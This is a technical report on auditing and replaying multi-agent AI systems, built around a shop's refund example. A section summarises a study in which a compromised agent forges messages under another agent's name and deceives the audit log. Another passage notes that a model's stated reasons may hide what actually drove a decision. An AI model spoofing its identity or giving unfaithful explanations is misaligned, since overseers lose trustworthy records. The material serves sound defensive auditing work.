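Loading the saved state is a poor way to test the refund decision. If the accountants asked the policy agent to judge the claim again, its model would receive the earlier finding with the question and would probably repeat it. Sending the original request to a new team with the same configuration would be a better test.

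MetaGPT's recovery runs only unfinished actions, as DeepWisdom's test showed, so it would probably run nothing if given the file from a completed refund. Here too, the shop would have to start a new run.

AutoGen has an optional cache that comes closer to recorded replay. According to Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.models.cache._chat_completion_cache*, the cache stores each of the model's answers under a hash of the request. If an identical request arrives later, it returns the stored answer, marked as cached, instead of calling the model. The shop would need to have used the cache during the original refund and kept its contents on disk or in a Redis database, because by default they last only as long as the program.

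The hash covers the messages, the tools, the output format and any extra arguments, but not the model's name. If the shop has since moved the policy agent to a cheaper model, the cache will still return the old model's answer. That suits a replay but would mislead anyone trying to test the new model. A request that differs by a single character, perhaps because a search result includes the time, has no stored answer, so the cache sends it to the live model without a warning. The cache doesn't cover running the tools, so a replay would actually run the payment tool.

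Developers can also supply the model's answers themselves. Microsoft's *autogen_ext.models.replay* describes a mock client that returns a prepared list of responses in order and raises an error when the list runs out. A developer could fill the list with answers from the saved messages and replace the payment tool with a dummy. But the client returns answers by position, so the policy agent would receive its old answer even if the code now sent a different request.

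### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the policy agent's model gives "yes" a 90% chance and "no" a 10% chance, it will refuse one refund in ten given identical input. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

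The model may also have changed, because the shop switched to another one or the provider released a new version. Tools and data change too. After the refund, the order record probably shows that the customer has been repaid, which gives the policy agent a good reason to refuse if the run is repeated. A LangGraph replay from the third checkpoint avoids this problem because the policy node receives the order record as it stood during the original run.

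Even with the same model, the same input and a temperature of zero, the answer can depend on how busy the server is. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

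The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on traffic. The programs that run on its graphics processors, called kernels, split up long sums differently for different batch sizes, so a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order from a quiet one. This usually changes the result only slightly, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first, and every later token then depends on that choice.

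Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. This is evidence against the common explanation that a model's outputs vary because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. The result did change when the researchers calculated one row alone instead of in a batch of 2,048.

### Making the model repeat itself

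The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A standard kernel might split a sum over 1,000 items into four pieces of 250, or into a different number of pieces when the load changes. The batch-invariant version always uses pieces of 256, which gives three full pieces and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The researchers separately measured how much deterministic generation slows the model, using a smaller model on one graphics processor. Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved version. The improved version took about 62% longer than the standard one.

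Two widely used programs for running open models now offer deterministic inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that it slows SGLang by about 34%. Developers turn it on with one setting, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*. SGLang also fixes the random seed, so a model repeats its answers even at temperatures above zero.

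The other program is vLLM, which Thinking Machines Lab used for its experiment. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as in beta and lists the models on which the developers have verified it, including several from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried an early version and found that none of the small models they tested gave batch-invariant results on their machines, although they did not test the model that vLLM's developers used.

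The shop can use these settings only if it runs the model on its own servers, because the provider of a hosted model controls the batching. It would also need to keep the same hardware and software versions, because a change in either can alter the result.

Batching changes a model's wording more often than its decision. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (ICML 2026) examined whether batching affects a model's refusals. Of 63 apparent changes, 17 were genuine changes in behaviour, about 0.16% of all tests. In a further test of 55 cases chosen because their scores had changed before, standard vLLM reproduced 22 of the changes and the batch-invariant mode reproduced none. These results suggest that batching alone would rarely turn a clear approval into a refusal, though the tests did not involve refund decisions.

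### Twenty steps at 95%

In a long run, even small chances of a different result add up. If each of *n* steps repeats its original result with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole run repeats with probability *pⁿ*. For 20 steps at 0.95, that gives

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The refund has only three steps, so its chance of repeating would be about 86%. For a 20-step run to have a 95% chance of repeating, each step would need a chance of about 99.7%.

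The assumption of independence is rough, because one cause can affect many steps. Suppose the only risk is a 5% chance that the provider has replaced the model, and that a new model would change every answer. Each step then has a 95% chance of repeating, and so does the whole run. If we know only that each step has a 95% chance of repeating, the chance that the whole 20-step run repeats could be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

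An early difference also changes the input to later steps. If the lookup agent returns a different order, the policy finding will probably differ too. But two findings with different wording may lead to the same $400 payment, so the answer also depends on whether the auditor compares the exact text or only the decision.

### Replaying recorded answers with Temporal

Recorded replay avoids these problems because it doesn't call the model again. A well-developed form is durable execution, which lets long-running programs survive crashes. Vanlightly (2025) explains that it relies on separating a program's control flow, which determines what happens next, from its side effects, such as payments. The control flow must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same steps. Side effects don't have to be deterministic, but they must be safe to repeat.

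Temporal is a durable-execution platform with a plugin for LangGraph. According to Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, developers should mark every node to run either as an activity, which can call models and outside services, or in the workflow, the deterministic code that coordinates the activities. Temporal records each activity's input and result in an event history.

If the shop ran all three agents as activities and its program crashed during the payment, the history would look roughly like this:

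```
1. run started          input: refund request
2. lookup scheduled     input: refund request
3. lookup completed     result: order record
4. policy scheduled     input: order record
5. policy completed     result: eligible yes, amount 400
6. approval scheduled   input: eligible yes, amount 400
```

Temporal doesn't restore a snapshot after the crash. As Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK* describes, it runs the workflow code again from the beginning with the original input:

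1. The code asks for the lookup agent. Temporal finds the completed lookup in the history and supplies the stored order record.
2. The code asks for the policy agent. Temporal supplies the stored finding without calling the model.
3. The conditional edge reads the finding and chooses the approval node, as it did the first time.
4. The code asks for the approval agent. The history contains no result for it, so this step has to run for real.

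Microsoft offers the same technique for Agent Framework through an extension based on Azure Durable Functions. *Bulletproof agents with the durable task extension for Microsoft Agent Framework* (greenie-msft, 2025) announced a public preview. The Python package reached version 1.0.0 on 9 November 2026 (Microsoft, *agent-framework-azurefunctions 1.0.0*, 2026).

### What breaks a recorded replay

The workflow code must request the same steps in the same order as in the original run. Temporal therefore does not allow it to make network calls, generate random numbers, read files or check the system clock. LangGraph's conditional edges always run in the workflow, so the same rule applies to them.

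Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and its conditional edge checks this against the system clock. The edge leads to the approval node on 2 November, 28 days after the purchase, but not in a replay on 2 December, when 58 days have passed. The history then contains an approval that the code no longer requests, so Temporal reports an error and the replay stops. The shop could avoid this by getting the time through Temporal, which, according to the company, returns the recorded time during a replay.

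Changes to the code can have the same effect. If the shop added a fraud check between the lookup and the policy agent, an old history would no longer match the new sequence. For an auditor to replay the refund, the shop must use one of Temporal's two solutions. It can keep the old version of the code running for old workflows, or write the new version so that it still follows the old path for them.

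Some changes don't cause a replay error, so an auditor could easily miss them. Temporal matches activities by type and identifier, without comparing their inputs or results. If the shop rewrote the policy agent's prompt after the refund, the replay would still succeed, because replay doesn't rerun the policy agent. A successful replay shows that the workflow code produces the recorded steps from the recorded answers, but not that the current policy agent would give those answers. The history, like LangGraph's checkpoints, may also lack the old prompt if the policy node built it internally.

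### Avoiding a second payment

During a replay, Temporal never repeats an activity that was reported as complete, but like LangGraph, it can still make the same payment twice. According to Temporal's *Activity Definition*, if the program crashes after finishing an activity but before reporting it, Temporal runs the activity again. An idempotency key can prevent the second payment here too. Temporal suggests building the key from the identifiers of the run and the activity, because both stay the same when it retries.

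An idempotency key is safer than limiting the activity to one attempt. Temporal's *What is idempotency?* points out that an activity with that limit may not run at all, in which case the customer would get nothing. The shop should also put the payment and the confirmation email in separate activities, so that a failed email doesn't cause Temporal to retry the payment too.

According to Temporal, LangGraph needs only its in-memory checkpointer when the two are used together. If the shop follows this advice, LangGraph's checkpoints disappear when the program stops, and the accountants have to use Temporal's event history as the main record.

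That history can expire as well. When Temporal published *Introducing Workflow History Export*, its cloud service kept histories for 30 days by default and 90 at most, though customers could export them to their own storage. A very long run can also exceed the size limit for a single history. Developers then continue the run in a new execution, and an auditor needs both histories.

The plugin doesn't support LangGraph's store inside activities, so the shop would have to keep its note about leniency in an outside database, where an auditor would have to look for it.

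### When running the agents again is useful

An auditor often only needs to reconstruct what happened. To find out what the agents did on 2 November, the accountants can read the stored order record, policy finding and amount without running anything. A recorded replay would also check that the shop's code produces a payment from those answers. It wouldn't detect a false record, because replaying an altered answer reproduces the altered version of events.

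Re-execution can help with a different question, which is whether a changed input would have changed the decision. Suppose the accountants suspect that the policy agent approved the refund only because of the note about leniency. They could test this in LangGraph as follows:

1. Copy the system to an isolated environment and replace the payment tool with a dummy.
2. Run the policy agent 50 times from the third checkpoint, with the note in place.
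3. Remove the note and run the agent another 50 times. If the note is in the graph's state, a fork with the edited value is enough. If the agent reads it from the store, they have to remove it there.
4. Compare the number of approvals.

If the agent approved the refund in 48 of 50 runs with the note and 5 of 50 without it, the note probably made the difference. If the counts were 48 and 47, it probably didn't. One run of each wouldn't be enough, because chance alone could produce different answers. Even without the comparison, if only 30 of the 50 runs with the note ended in approval, the original decision was partly luck.

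To run the test, the accountants need the model and the prompt that the policy agent used on 2 November. If the provider has withdrawn that model, they can test only its replacement, which may weigh the note differently.

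## Can an auditor tell which agent made a decision, and on what grounds?

The saved state usually names the agent or node that produced each output, but the name can be wrong, and the instructions and inputs that would explain the decision are often missing. A trace, which is a separate record of calls and timings, can supply many of them if the developer turned on tracing before the run. Even with a full record, the best automated methods for finding where a run failed often pick the wrong step.

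### Authorship fields compared

| | AutoGen | MetaGPT | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| What identifies the author | `source` on each message | `sent_from` and `cause_by` on each message | the name of the node whose output LangGraph saved |
| What sets it | the agent's code | the role's code, or a default | LangGraph, or the person making a manual edit |
| What it leaves out | why the manager chose that agent | attempts inside an action | who made a manual edit |

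MetaGPT's fields are the most specific. An auditor could use them to tell whether the policy agent sent a message while selecting the rules or while judging the refund, whereas AutoGen's `source` would identify only the agent.

Microsoft's saved-state format for an AutoGen selector team records the previous speaker but not why that speaker was chosen. If a team skipped its policy agent and went straight to its approval agent, the `source` fields would show the order of speakers, but not whether the model or a developer's function had chosen the approval agent. An auditor would need to know which of them made the choice to assign responsibility for it.

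In LangGraph, an auditor can often work out why a node ran. If a conditional edge uses ordinary code, the auditor can run the version of that code used at the time on the saved state and see which node it selects. This doesn't work if the edge calls a model to make the choice.

### Manual edits in LangGraph

LangGraph lets a developer attribute a state edit to a particular node, because it uses a node's position in the graph to decide what runs next. The new checkpoint then "records that node as having produced the update", according to LangChain. If the developer doesn't choose a node, LangGraph uses the last one that updated the state, unless that is ambiguous, according to LangChain's *update_state*. So if an employee corrected a refund amount just after the policy agent had finished, without choosing a node, the checkpoint would record the correction as the policy agent's.

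The checkpoint's `source` is still "update", so an auditor can search a thread's history for edits. The search should also include "fork", which LangChain lists as the source of a checkpoint copied from another.

Anyone reading the results node by node could easily miss the "update" label. In a forum thread begun by sasharosca, *Restoring to checkpoint doesn't resume from node of checkpoint*, another user posted LangGraph's source code for handling edits. If the chosen node was due to run next, the code stores the edit as the result of that node's waiting task. Suppose an employee opened the refund's third checkpoint, where the policy agent was next, and entered `eligible: yes` in its name. The history would then show a policy task with the result "yes", although the policy agent never ran. Only the next checkpoint would have the label. The posted code may differ from the current release,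 so an auditor should test this on the installed version.

The code stores neither the employee's name nor the chosen node's name in the new checkpoint's metadata. The shop could add a state field for the editor's name and require employees to fill it in, or keep a log of who used the editing tool.

LangChain's guide to checkpointers includes `writes`, the metadata field for node outputs, but its API reference does not. If the field is missing, an auditor can use the node outputs that LangGraph stores separately, each linked to a task named after a node.

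AutoGen's and MetaGPT's saved files have no field that marks an edit. If a developer corrected a message by hand and loaded the file, the correction would look like the agent's own words.

### When the name in the log is false

Authorship fields contain whatever name the program writes there, which may not be the name of the agent that acted. Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026), in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, tested how far an audit log can mislead when an attacker controls one agent. They used a pipeline they had built for clinical research, which had passed its own tests. Its agents communicate through a relay that checks each message against a policy and logs it.

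In the first version, the compromised agent sent 100 messages under another agent's name, and the log recorded all 100 as genuine. An investigator would have examined the wrong agent, along with its model, prompt and data. According to Alzahrani and Alaskar, a log that is trusted but wrong is arguably worse than no log.

In the second version, each agent had its own credential, and the relay identified the sender by that credential instead of by the name in the message. Only the operator could read the log. This version blocked all 1,200 attempts in twelve kinds of test and logged refused messages under the agent that had sent them. The changes to the relay took about 80 lines of Python. They added about 0.23 milliseconds per message, which is negligible next to the seconds a model call can take, and reduced throughput by 8% with 16 simultaneous senders.

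The experiment used two agents on one machine, with a scripted attacker and no language model. It shows what a compromised agent could do to such a log, but not how often this would happen. The study tested a custom pipeline, not AutoGen, MetaGPT or LangGraph.

The shop could apply the same principle by running its approval agent as a separate process with its own credential for the payment service. The payment service's log would then record which credential authorised the $400, whatever the agents' messages contained. If all three agents run in one program instead, their names in the saved state are only as reliable as that program's code. For human approvals, the shop should take the approver's name from its login system, not from an agent's message.

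### What a trace adds

A trace consists of spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a model call, and has a start time, an end time and the identifier of the span that contains it. A monitoring tool uses these identifiers to display the run as a tree. For the refund, it might look like this:

```
refund run
  lookup agent
    model call       prompt, model name, settings, answer
    order search     order number, order record
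  policy agent
    model call       prompt, model name, settings, answer
  approval agent
    model call       prompt, model name, settings, answer
    payment tool     amount 400, payment confirmation
```

The policy agent's prompt would include the refund rules in force on 2 November, which the saved state often lacks. If all three agents had access to the payment tool, the payment span's position in the nesting would also show which one used it.

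AutoGen and Microsoft Agent Framework produce traces through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data. LangGraph developers usually use LangSmith. MetaGPT writes an ordinary program log, so the shop would have to add its own tracing. None of them keeps a complete trace unless the developer sets it up:

| | What the developer has to set up |
|---|---|
| AutoGen | a destination for the spans, and a separate package that records the model calls |
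| Agent Framework | a destination for the spans, and a setting that includes sensitive data (prompts, answers, and tool arguments and results) |
| LangGraph with LangSmith | a LangSmith account and the setting that turns tracing on |

Agent Framework leaves out the sensitive data by default because prompts may contain customers' personal details. The accountants could therefore see that the policy agent called a particular model at 10:15, but not the prompt or the response. A developer can also configure OpenTelemetry to keep only a sample of runs, so a missing trace doesn't prove that a run never happened.

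The auditor then has to match the trace to the saved state. LangGraph makes this fairly easy, because LangChain's reference lists the identifier of the run that created a checkpoint in the checkpoint's metadata. If the shop's LangSmith traces use the same identifier, the accountants can go from the fourth checkpoint to the prompt behind it. AutoGen's saved state has no run identifier, so the shop would have to store the trace's identifier next to the saved file. In Agent Framework, the shop could write the identifier into the shared state. Without a common identifier, the accountants would have to match traces to saved states by time, and they could easily confuse two refunds processed at the same moment.

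### Finding the agent behind a failure

The agent that carries out a harmful action may not be the one that made the mistake. If the lookup agent returned the wrong order, the policy agent could approve the refund and the approval agent could pay it, each acting correctly on the information it had. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" to mean finding the responsible agent and step.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated all of the systems except Magentic-One. The tasks were questions that required web searches, files and other tools. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

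The benchmark defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run:

t* = min { t : correcting step t turns the failure into a success }

For the wrong order, t* is the lookup agent's search, because a correct search would have prevented the payment.

The researchers tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the mistake in a log. GPT-4o read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. The table gives the average accuracy across both types of system, with and without access to the task's correct answer.

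| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The two best results come from different methods. Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o compare the agents, but it then picked the right step less often than chance. On the longest logs (93 to 130 steps), all three methods had a step accuracy close to zero. They were better at identifying which agent caused the most failures across many runs. A shop could use such a method to find its least reliable agent, but not to settle a single disputed refund.

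In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to identify the agent and the step that caused a failure. In training, the model got partial credit for a step close to the right one. They first built a set of more than 2,000 failed runs with known causes. For some, they had a model correct one step at a time and rerun the rest until the task succeeded, which follows the definition above directly. For others, they started with a successful run and introduced a mistake at a known step.

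*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) passes each log through an existing language model and trains a second, smaller network on that model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the log. The table compares step accuracy on Who&When in the setting where methods don't receive the correct answer.

| Method | Generated systems | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
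| AgenTracer (2025) | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| ReCast (October 2026) | 45.4% | 33.3% |

Progress has been quick, but ReCast still picks the wrong step in more than half of the cases. On the generated systems, Claude Sonnet 4 found the right step slightly more often than AgenTracer when it wasn't given the correct answer, at 38.8%.

ReCast did much better on two other benchmarks, scoring 84.1% and 91.4%, after training on examples from those benchmarks. This suggests that a company with many labelled failures from its own system could build a tool far more accurate than a general-purpose one. A ranked list can also help an auditor when the first guess is wrong. On one set of 85 failures, ReCast put the right step first in 35.7% of cases and among its top five in 78.0%.

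### What fuller records changed

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote, but not everything they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) that for at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from such logs.

TraceElephant is a benchmark built from 220 failed runs of three systems. Software between the agents and the model recorded every request and response without any change to the agents' code. Each record includes the full input to every step, the output and the tool calls, as well as metadata such as the agents' prompts and the system's design. The researchers then removed parts of the record and measured how well a model-based agent, which had the correct answer to each task, could find the cause of each failure.

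| Record available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The full record raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, a relative gain of 76%. The inputs made more difference than the metadata, and the frameworks' saved states record inputs the least consistently. An investigator who has only the outputs can see that the policy agent's finding came after the order record, but not whether the agent received that record in full, in part or in altered form.

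The ability to rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy slightly further, to 33%. Removing the correct answer lowered step accuracy from 30% to 26%. Auditors often don't have that answer, because the dispute may be about whether the refund was wrong.

Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One. The agent identified 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third, probably because an early error may have no visible effect until much later. A wrong order number from the lookup agent would be such an early error, although a three-agent run is much shorter than most in the benchmark.

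TraceElephant also defines responsibility differently from Who&When. If a later agent had the job of checking for an error and missed it, TraceElephant holds that agent responsible, because the run could still have been saved until then. Suppose the shop had told the policy agent to confirm that the order matched the customer's request. The lookup agent would be responsible for the wrong refund under Who&When's definition, but the policy agent would be responsible under TraceElephant's. The shop can't settle this from a log, so it has to choose a definition before asking which agent was responsible.

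Even experts with full records disagreed. Chen and colleagues' annotators initially had an agreement score of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some apparent errors by automated methods may therefore reflect debatable labels.

### Stated reasons and real causes

Suppose the policy agent wrote, "The customer returned the item within 30 days, so the order qualifies." The accountants can check this against the order record and the shop's rules. If the customer returned the item after 45 days, the stated reason is false and the finding is unsupported. If the customer returned it after 28 days, the reason justifies the refund, but it may not be why the model approved the refund.

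A model produces its explanation in the same way as the rest of its answer, by predicting text. If it writes "yes" before the reason, the reason can't have led to the "yes" and may only be a plausible argument for an answer already given. If the reason comes first, it can influence the decision, but the model may still leave out something else that did. The note about leniency could have tipped the decision without appearing in the explanation. Longer reasoning that the model writes before its final answer, and that a framework saves, can have the same omissions.

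Evidence of what the agent received is more dependable, though it answers a narrower question:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The exact input to the policy agent's model | what information was available to it | which parts affected the answer |
| The instructions in force at the time | which rules it should have applied | whether it applied them |
| The stated reason | whether the finding has a valid justification | whether that reason led to the finding |
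| Repeated runs with and without the note | whether the note tends to change the answer | whether it did so on 2 November |

The accountants can at least use the input to rule out some explanations. If the note about leniency was not in the prompt and no other agent had passed on its contents, it can't have influenced the policy agent. If the note was in the prompt, they know only that it might have influenced the agent. Similarly, in their scheme for tracing evidence, Wang and colleagues record only a "candidate" link when content may have passed from a source into a conclusion but nothing establishes that the source supports it. If the policy agent's finding repeated a phrase from the note, that would be a candidate link and a good reason to run the comparison with and without the note.

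The accountants may often not need the real cause, because they can decide whether the $400 was due by applying the shop's rules to the order themselves. They do need it to predict whether the same thing will happen again, for example if the note is still in memory and could lead the policy agent to approve the customer's next claim.

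## Would an event log in place of snapshots close the gaps?

An event log would close some of the gaps. It preserves every change that passes through it, and if it also stores what the models and tools returned, a program can replay a run without calling them again. But the log doesn't show why a model gave a particular answer, and it omits anything that happened outside it. Three designs from 2026 build an agent system around such a log, but none comes with a test of whether an auditor could use the log to settle a dispute.

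### The refund as seven events

Under the pattern that Fowler describes in *Event Sourcing*, a program changes its state only by processing an event, and it keeps the events in order for as long as it keeps the state. Each state follows from the one before it:

sₙ = apply(sₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the *n*th event, and `apply` is ordinary code that updates the state. Anyone with the log and the code can start from an empty state, s₀, and compute every later state. The table shows these states for a version of the refund in which the policy agent first refuses.

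| *n* | Event | Eligible | Amount approved | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer requests a refund | unknown | none | $0 |
| 2 | The lookup agent finds the order | unknown | none | $0 |
| 3 | The policy agent refuses because the return date is missing | no | none | $0 |
| 4 | The lookup agent adds the return date | no | none | $0 |
| 5 | The policy agent approves $400 | yes | $400 | $0 |
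| 6 | The approval agent requests a payment of $400 | yes | $400 | $0 |
| 7 | The payment service confirms the payment | yes | $400 | $400 |

For event 5, `apply` sets "eligible" to yes and the amount to $400. For event 7, it adds $400 to the total paid.

Fowler lists three things a program can do with such a log. It can discard the current state and rebuild it from the events. It can stop the rebuild partway, so the accountants could process three events and see the refusal. It can also replace an incorrect event and reprocess the later ones to find out what should have happened.

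The last of these works poorly with agents. Suppose event 2 contained the wrong order. If the accountants corrected it and reprocessed the later events, event 5 would still approve $400, because the log contains the policy agent's finding about the wrong order. They would have to run the agent again to learn what it would have decided about the right one.

Separate events for requesting and confirming the payment help after a crash. If the log ended at event 6, the accountants would know to ask the payment service whether it had sent the money. A LangGraph checkpoint would show only that the approval node was next. But the log has this advantage only if the program stores event 6 before it contacts the payment service.

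### How ESAA runs a project

ESAA is the design that dos Santos Filho proposed when he criticised AutoGen, MetaGPT and LangGraph for storing snapshots. It is meant for software projects, and its agents can't write to the project or to the log. A program called the orchestrator does both:

1. The orchestrator gives an agent a task, along with the relevant part of the project's state.
2. The agent returns a structured result in JSON. It can propose changes to files or report a problem.
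3. The orchestrator checks the result against a fixed format and against a contract for that type of task. It rejects anything that breaks the rules and logs the rejection.
4. It appends the accepted result to the log, `activity.jsonl`.
5. It applies the file changes.
6. It recomputes the project view, `roadmap.json`, which lists the tasks and their status.
7. It processes the whole log again and compares the hash of the resulting view with the stored hash.

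Nobody can reopen a finished task. If it turns out to contain a fault, the orchestrator creates a new task for the repair, so the log records both tasks.

Dos Santos Filho is inconsistent about the order of steps 4 and 5. The abstract puts the log entry before the file change, but the description of the implementation puts the file change first. A crash between the two steps would leave a logged event with no file change under the first order, and an unlogged file change under the second. The unlogged change is worse for an auditor, because nothing in the log would point to it.

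The hash check covers the tasks but not the contents of the project's files, so an employee could edit the source code by hand and the check would still pass. In the paper's pseudocode, it also compares the recomputed hash only with the hash stored in `roadmap.json`, not with the task list in that file. Someone who changed a task's status there but left the stored hash alone would get the result "ok".

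What ESAA replays, then, is the project view. It doesn't repeat a model's decision or test whether the model would make it again.

Agents in the published version can propose only file changes, so the shop would have to extend it to handle refunds. It would need to add a proposal type for payments and write orchestrator code to carry them out. This separation would limit what a compromised agent could do, since the policy agent could propose a finding but couldn't send money.

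### Two projects built with ESAA

Dos Santos Filho tried the design on a landing page for a website and on a dashboard for a clinic.

| | Landing page | Clinical dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 9 | 50, of which 31 were complete |
| Events | 49 | 86 |
| Agents | three tools, without concurrent work | four agents, partly at the same time |
| Duration | one session | about 15 hours |
| Types of event | 15 | 5 |
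| Rejected results | 0 | 0 |
| Hash check | ok | ok for the completed part |

The dashboard's four agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their log was only about 15 KB. The paper estimates that the required format adds 200 to 500 tokens to each model call, a small overhead.

The projects show that several models can coordinate through a log and that a program can recompute the task list from it. Their evidence for the claims about auditing is much weaker.

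The orchestrator never rejected a result, so neither project tested whether it would stop a bad one. The dashboard's log could not have recorded a rejection, because it had no event type for one. It also had no event types for handing a task to an agent, writing a file or running the hash check. Dos Santos Filho left these out because a reader can infer them from the remaining events, which record an agent claiming a task and later completing it. But a reader can infer only which files the orchestrator should have written, not what it wrote. Similarly, if the refund log dropped events 6 and 7 because an approval normally leads to a payment, it would lose the amount the shop actually paid.

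The dashboard had 31 finished tasks but only 30 completion events. Perhaps one task was already complete when the log began, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. An auditor would want an explanation, because the system's state is supposed to come entirely from its log.

The evidence that agents worked at the same time comes from one minute in which Gemini finished a task while Claude Opus claimed five others. Dos Santos Filho did not run another framework on either project, so the results can't show that ESAA leaves a better record than LangGraph would have.

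### Later versions of ESAA

The software has since fixed some of these faults. The PyPI page for *esaa-core* describes a public beta that logs every file write with a hash of the file before and after, and keeps a copy of the new contents. It prepares the files, appends the event, and only then moves the files into place. If the program crashes after appending the event, it can use the log to finish the write. It also compares the stored project view itself with the recomputed one. By default, a reviewer with a quality-assurance role must approve finished work.

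*ESAA-Security* (Dos Santos Filho, 2026) adapts the design to software security audits, with 95 checks in 16 areas. It proposes comparing the system with a model given only a prompt and with one given only the checklist, but it reports no results. It acknowledges that poor checks would produce "well-governed but substantively weak audits". Similarly, if the shop's refund rules are bad, an event log will accurately record bad decisions.

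### Replaying stored answers with ActiveGraph

Yohei Nakajima's *The Log is the Agent*, from May 2026, describes ActiveGraph, which logs model and tool calls and the resulting changes. ActiveGraph has no orchestrator. Each piece of agent code runs when a certain kind of change occurs and adds new events. In the shop's system, an "order found" event would start the policy agent, whose finding would then start the approval agent.

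Every event records the component that produced it and usually the event that triggered it. The accountants could follow these links from the payment back to the customer's request. But the links show only what triggered an event, not everything that influenced it. If the policy agent read the note about leniency, the note might have changed its answer, but the link would still point to the order. The accountants would have to look for the note in the logged model request.

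During a replay, ActiveGraph looks up each model answer by a hash of the whole request, which includes the model's name, the messages, the tool definitions and the output format. It looks up each tool result by the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. This method comes closer to a full recorded replay than AutoGen's cache, which stores only model answers.

There are two modes:

- **Strict replay** runs the agent code again and compares each new event with the recorded one. It stops at the first difference.
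- **Permissive replay** is the default when loading a run. It uses stored answers where the requests match and makes new calls where they don't.

The agent code has to follow much the same rules as Temporal's workflow code to pass a strict replay. ActiveGraph doesn't enforce these rules in advance, so someone would discover a forbidden check of the system clock only by replaying the refund.

Permissive replay could be risky for the shop. If a developer changed the approval agent's prompt, ActiveGraph would call the model again, and the model might choose a different amount. A payment call with a different amount would have no stored result, so it could go to the real payment service.

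ActiveGraph can also branch a run at any event and reuse the stored answers up to that point. If a developer changes a setting at step 150 of 200, only the steps from there on need new calls. Nakajima writes that most agent frameworks can't do this, and that the rest typically have to rerun the earlier steps. LangGraph is an exception, because its forks don't rerun them.

The evidence is one demonstration, in which ActiveGraph researches three companies for an investor. It produced 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and two runs left identical logs. But all the answers came from recordings supplied with the software. The result shows that ActiveGraph behaves the same way when it receives the same answers, which replay requires, but not how well it records a live run with errors, timeouts and real payments. The paper also leaves open how several programs should write to one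 log at the same time.

### Computing the model's input from the log in L3M

An auditor often needs to know what a model received, and none of the four frameworks reliably keeps that in its saved state. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a system from Amazon that computes the model's input from the log. It works as follows:

1. Everything that reaches an agent, such as a message, a model's answer or a tool's result, enters a queue.
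2. A single process takes items from the queue and appends them to the agent's log.
3. This process works out from the log what has to happen next, for example a model call. It appends that too and saves the log.
4. Only then does the call begin. Its result goes into the queue.

Before each model call, L3M rebuilds the conversation from the log. If someone rewinds the policy agent by two turns, those turns stay in the log and a new entry records the rewind, but the turns are left out of the model's input. When a summary replaces old messages in the input, the originals also stay in the log. An auditor could therefore read both what happened and what was in the model's input at the time, which AutoGen's saved messages don't always show.

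The first entry in the log is the agent's system prompt. If the shop had written the 250-dollar limit there, the accountants could read the limit that applied on 2 November. L3M also adds short notes to each request, depending on the model, but doesn't log them. To reproduce a request exactly, an auditor would need the notes and the version of the software that assembled it.

Each agent has its own log, so the accountants would have to read three logs and match up the messages. L3M helps because it itself adds the sender's name to each message, so an agent can't write under another's name.

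L3M logs a call before starting it, so the record that the approval agent was about to pay survives a crash. The crash can still leave it unknown whether the payment went through. Eisenach and colleagues say that the log recovers the conversation, but that someone may have to reconcile any effects outside the system with the service concerned.

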